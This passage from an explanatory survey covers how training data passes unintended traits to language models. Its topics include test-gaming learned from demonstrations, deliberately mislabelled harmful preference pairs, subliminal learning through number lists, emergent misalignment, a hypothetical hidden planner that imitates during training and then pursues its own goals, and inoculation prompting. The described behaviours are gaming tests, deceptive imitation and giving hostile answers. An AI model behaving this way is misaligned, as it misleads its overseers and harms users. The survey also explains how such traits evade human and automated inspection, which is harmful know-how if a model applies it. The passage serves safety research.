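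Nobody has trained a model on the programs alone, which would be the most informative follow-up. If the reasoning is the cause, most of the effect should disappear. Hu, Wright and colleagues offer some indirect support in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often.

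Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models game tests. But companies can easily create the same conditions. Suppose the team was told to discourage refunds when it wrote its 200 answers, and the supervisors rejected every false statement. The remaining answers could all be true and still dwell on exceptions and paperwork. If the training prompts omit the instruction to discourage refunds, the model learns to answer this way by default.

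### One set of pairs, three objectives

It would be useful to know how much of an unintended preference comes from the data and how much from the objective. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, held the data fixed. They generated 1,000 questions about either medicine or finance, each with one sound answer and one that was plausible but harmful, matched for length and hedging. Then they deliberately labeled the harmful answer as the preferred one and trained in three ways:

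- SFT used only the harmful answers, so the model never saw the sound ones.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) used both. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula with the score $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began.
- The third method trained an existing reward model on the same pairs.

The test used 799 pairs, written by a different language model, that covered eight kinds of advice, from law to sports. The table shows how often each system favored the harmful answer.

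| Underlying model | Training subject | Before training | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The "before" column is for the language models. The Llama reward model had favored none of the harmful answers. Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, but they measured the two kinds of model differently. They compared a reward model's scores directly, while for a language model they compared the average log-probability per token, which also depends on how ordinary the wording is.

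The comparison between SFT and DPO, which also trains on the rejected answers, is cleaner. With Llama, DPO shifted the preference more than SFT did. With Qwen, SFT shifted it about three times as far as DPO did. Leaving out the rejected answers therefore does not reliably make the shift smaller.

Imitation also changed what the models wrote more than DPO did. When Puri and Prakash asked open-ended questions unrelated to the training subjects, 1.2% to 8% of the SFT models' answers were harmful, compared with none of the DPO models' 800 answers. This is probably because SFT directly raises the probability of harmful text, while DPO only has to widen the gap between the probabilities of two answers, which it can do by making the sound answer less probable.

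A control experiment produced a smaller unintended preference from harmless data. Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the preferred one was more polite. Afterwards, the model favored the harmful answer in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22.2% of the medical ones. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3. Harmless training pairs can therefore weaken a preference that the designers wanted to keep, if the choice between the answers doesn't depend on that preference.

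### The safety case for imitation

The imitators described so far copied too much or the wrong thing, but copying people may be a considerable advantage when it comes to the most serious risks. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate well, and a system that took control and let people die out would be a poor imitation of anyone. A reward maximizer lacks this protection because it chooses whichever action earns the most reward, even if it understands exactly what people want.

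An earlier theorem, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), makes part of this precise. It applies to an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead.

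Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. In one, David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal" may be a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first and pursue goals without human limits. They reply that the learned rule has to fit the whole dataset, and a rule that predicts human behavior in most situations and perfect optimization in a few would be needlessly complicated. Krueger's argument would be stronger if every demonstration were optimal, but they doubt that anyone could build such a dataset, because people generally cannot recognize optimal actions.

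Another argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that training might produce an imitator containing a hidden planner, which would imitate people during training and pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the planner would only pass along the output of whatever part of the network predicts human behavior. A constant could do that job, so training should gradually remove the planner or put its capacity to better use. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive.

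The case assumes that people provided the demonstrations and that the system predicts them well, even in situations unlike any in the data. Nobody has recorded what a person does with absolute power over everyone else, so the imitator must extrapolate to that situation. Causal confusion shows that an imitator can predict its recordings very well and still behave unlike the demonstrator once its own actions change what happens next. The resulting failures, such as a car not braking, are not attempts to seize power, though, and Cohen and Hutter's claim is only about extinction. The test-gaming experiment breaks the first assumption, because its demonstrations came from a language model under an instruction that the training data left out, but developers often use a model's outputs as demonstrations.

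Most advanced systems don't meet the conditions anyway. Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners that training keeps close to an imitative base model. Their experiment with the silent teacher showed how far such a system can move from that model while staying within its limit.

Filtering weakens the case more gradually, because it multiplies the probability of whatever passes, as a quantilizer does. If supervisors approve only 2% of a policy's answers in each of three successive rounds of training, a harmful answer that they mistakenly approve every time can become 125,000 times as common. Each round is ordinary imitation of approved examples, but the resulting policy is much closer to a reward maximizer than to the people who wrote the first answers. When an automatic checker selects the answers, as in mathematics, developers can also collect successes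 that no person could have produced or recognized, which undercuts Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger in those fields.

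## Traits that pass through examples unrelated to them

Anyone who reads the company's 200 answers can see that they are long and formal. But a training set can also have features that no reader would notice, because they are slight statistical tendencies spread over thousands of examples. Researchers have found such features mainly in distillation, in which one language model learns to imitate another's outputs. Developers use distillation to make cheaper models, and they often filter the outputs first, much as the company's supervisors reject bad answers.

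### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to give a language model a preference for owls. They asked this "teacher" to continue sequences of numbers and discarded every completion that broke a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the remaining completions. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, although its training data contained no mention of owls.

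The study appeared in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. The second group is a control, because any training on numbers might change how a model talks about animals.

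Code and step-by-step reasoning about mathematics also transmitted traits. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers became misaligned, meaning that they gave harmful or hostile answers, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, thinks the largest AI companies are more likely to transmit malicious traits by accident than on purpose, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026).

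Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed any references to the trait. They read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data. They also put examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The numbers also had little effect on most other models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano transmitted a preference to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). If the numbers had a general association with owls, they should have affected every model.

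### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are, if both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher has taken one small training step $\Delta_T$ that lowers some loss, for instance one that rewards naming owls. On an input $x$, its outputs change by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The student now takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's on $x$. With step size $\eta$, that step is

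$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. The teacher's step pointed straight downhill on the owl loss, so the student's step lowers that loss too, at least to a first approximation. If the teacher's step has no effect on the teacher's outputs for $x$, the student doesn't move. The argument holds even when $x$ has nothing to do with owls.

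If the student started from different weights, it would have a different $J$, and the gap between the two models' outputs would also reflect their other differences. The product would no longer be a square, so it could have either sign.

In a test with a small image classifier, a student learned to recognize handwritten digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's outputs for the digit classes. But the theorem covers only a single small training step and does not give the size of the effect. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, whereas the owl teacher kept its original weights and was given a different prompt.

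In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give an argument that covers teachers whose trait comes from a system prompt. If the student's weights stay fixed and only its system prompt can vary, the KL divergence that SFT minimizes is zero when the student has the teacher's prompt and, under mild conditions, only then. With enough data, the instruction to love owls therefore explains the numbers better than any other prompt, even though nobody could guess it by reading them.

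In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the teacher's internal activations with and without its prompt and found that most of the prompt's effect amounted to adding one fixed vector. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Normal training gave the student a closely aligned vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed over half of the trait-related behavior.

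A vector of this kind can make a model talk about owls and also slightly change which digits it writes. The student learns the vector because it helps predict the digits, and so the student also starts talking about owls. The effect on digits is mostly specific to one model, which would explain why the numbers rarely influence another. Blank and colleagues could also predict which of 16 animal preferences would transmit. For four of the animals, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and neither did training on the numbers.

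### Replications and limits

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with Qwen2.5-7B and extended the tests to politicians, actors and chess moves. A Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. One trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.53.

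Other results were weaker. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with either.

The training method also affects whether a trait passes to the student. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transmission was weak when these matrices had very little or very much capacity, and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. The system prompt also affected the results. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% when the test had no system prompt, compared with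 9% before training. A developer who tests a model without the system prompt used in training could therefore miss an acquired trait.

Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong, though. Hu and colleagues trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, without LoRA. This strengthened the effect and produced it in Llama models that had shown very little of it. Their method for recovering the teacher's prompt had also worked on the Llama data before this change, so a student's failure to learn a trait does not show that the trait is missing from the data.

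The company's 200 answers are probably too few to transmit a trait in this way. Demonstrations of the effect usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). The risk is greater if a language model drafts or rewrites many answers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal. The student models' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. If the company's drafting model had been instructed to promote a premium plan, removing every answer that mentions the plan might not prevent the trained model from learning to favor it.

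### Hidden effects in ordinary preference data

A hidden trait can also come from the choice of examples, even if no model with that trait wrote them. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) took an existing set of preference pairs and measured how much a system prompt describing some behavior increased a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. They then trained student models, without that prompt, on the pairs with the largest increases. The students also learned from the rejected answers, so this was not training on positive examples alone.

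The method, called logit-linear selection, relies on a regularity in language models. To a good approximation, the log-probability of an answer $r$ to a question $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is a product of two vectors:

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

Adding a system prompt $s$ thus shifts the model in a direction $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. Most training examples have nothing to do with the behavior that $s$ describes, but nearly all have a slight positive or negative component along $v$. Selecting the examples with positive components makes those components add up.

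Suppose every selected example contributes 0.01 along $v$ and about 1 in a random direction. The total along $v$ grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the random contributions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number.

| Selected examples | Total along $v$ | Typical size of the random part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 200 |

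Someone who reads a hundred of these examples would find almost nothing, but training on all of them could change the model's behavior considerably.

Some student models came to prefer a particular animal even though the researchers had removed every training example that mentioned it. Others answered in a foreign language after training only on English text, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), a co-author of the study, describes a student that compared personal finances to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes".

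Unlike the owl numbers, the selected pairs also worked on models with other architectures. Aden-Ali and colleagues propose that this is because different models have roughly the same $\psi$. If models represent questions and answers in similar ways, pairs that favor a behavior in one model should favor it in another. Models' representations of random-looking digits probably have much less in common. But the study's formal guarantee does not cover this transfer, because it assumes that the model that selects the pairs is close to the one that trains on them.

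Hu and colleagues provide independent evidence from an experiment in which a small OLMo model selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or misalignment. Compared with training on random pairs, training on the selected pairs increased the chosen trait in all five student models, including four unrelated to the selector. They also report that ordinary subliminal learning can cross between models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of topics, so using a different student model is not a reliable safeguard in either case.

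Selecting examples should also pass on a trait when the data contains only good answers, but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to be less effective. Fine-tuning answers tend to be less varied, and they all push the model toward some other behavior they share. With preference pairs, whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The company could still introduce a slight bias by accident if it used a language model with an unusual system prompt to choose its examples.

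### Narrow examples with broad effects

In other cases, a reader can see the unusual feature in the examples but can't tell how far its effects will spread. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to put security flaws into code without telling the user. A competent programmer could have found the flaws in the training examples, but the model also became more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Similarly, Puri and Prakash's models gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on bad medical or financial advice.

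"Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit a dataset of insecure code. The size principle would favor the narrower rule, but Syla and Li (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on the same lecture, that training moves the model in a more general malicious direction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment, but they did not find a strong one. The misalignment varied across test questions, and the model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would bring it out.

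The pattern does not appear on every measure. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on either secure or insecure code and measured how often it responded unsafely to attack prompts. The rate rose from 40.8% to 45.4% with insecure code and to 47.9% with secure code, so the flaws in the code cannot explain the increase on this test.

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described "weird generalization", in which a few consistent examples lead a model to adopt a whole persona or historical period. It might learn to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests for this persona with 81 questions, including what year it is and where a seriously ill person should go. It also lists seven forbidden keywords, among them "Victorian" and "industrial revolution". A text can avoid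 all seven and still refer obviously to the period by mentioning telegraphs and horse-drawn carriages.

If the company's 200 answers all came from a time when customers ordered by fax, a reviewer would see the fax numbers but would find it much harder to foresee that a model trained on the answers might also assume customers have no smartphones. Only tests on other subjects can show what the model has inferred. Inspecting the owl numbers doesn't reveal even a clue like the fax numbers.

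### Predicting a trait before training

Wang and colleagues tried to predict such changes without training the model. They ran the training examples through it, averaged its internal activations at the last token, and added this average to its activations while it answered test questions. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's judgments of the examples had detected nothing. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, and how often the method predicted it would after training on data with a hidden preference for that target.

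| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York, where the rate fell. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the hidden preference did not cause most of that fall. For pandas, the prediction took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for training.

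The method is less useful in practice than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A developer who has not yet trained the model would not know which strength to trust, and would also have to know which targets to ask about.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, looks for traits in training data without needing a list of suspected ones. It first finds a string of artificial token vectors that, used as a system prompt, make the training data as probable as possible. It then has the model put this prompt into words and keeps the wording that best fits the data. On numbers generated by teacher models with a favorite animal, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the animal. When the researchers diluted the numbers with unrelated ones, SALVE still named the animal whenever the mixture changed a student model's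 behavior.

SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the teacher's preference by altering its activations instead of its prompt. On the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment, at least one of three runs usually produced a strong hint of the trait. But some recovered prompts also contained invented details. For example, one with a promise of only compliments also described the speaker as "very judgmental about carbs".

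### Changing the source or the wording

A developer who suspects a hidden trait could get the training data from a model with different starting weights from the student's. This generally works for number sequences, but the selected preference pairs and broad sets of prompts can affect even unrelated models. The student will also still copy the new teacher's visible habits.

Rewriting the data is not reliable either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing step-by-step reasoning did not robustly both prevent transmission and preserve what the student was supposed to learn. Freezing some of the student's layers did not consistently help. Gisler and colleagues' results suggest that a paraphrasing model with a trait of its own may add that trait to the data.

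### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the data but adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without that prompt, the model very rarely showed the broad misalignment that training on such code otherwise causes.

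Training with an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait weakens how much the model learns that trait, probably in part because SFT pushes less on tokens that are already probable. Suppose a model gives an unwanted token a probability $\pi$ of 0.1 under a neutral prompt and 0.8 under an instruction that asks for it. The push, $1-\pi$, falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so training changes the model's default behavior much less. Deleting such an instruction before training has the opposite effect, which is how a model trained on Azarbal and colleagues' honest programs learned to game tests.

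The instruction therefore has to bring out the unwanted behavior in the model before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction did this, the less of the behavior remained after training. Ideally the instruction has little effect on the behavior developers want to teach, because otherwise the model learns less of that too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts for harmful traits often failed to bring out those traits, possibly because the model refused. The most effective of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

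Inoculation also hides a trait more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues easily brought back the misalignment with the system prompt "You are evil". Even "You write secure code" brought back some of it, so a developer using the model as a coding assistant could trigger the behavior by accident with that harmless instruction.
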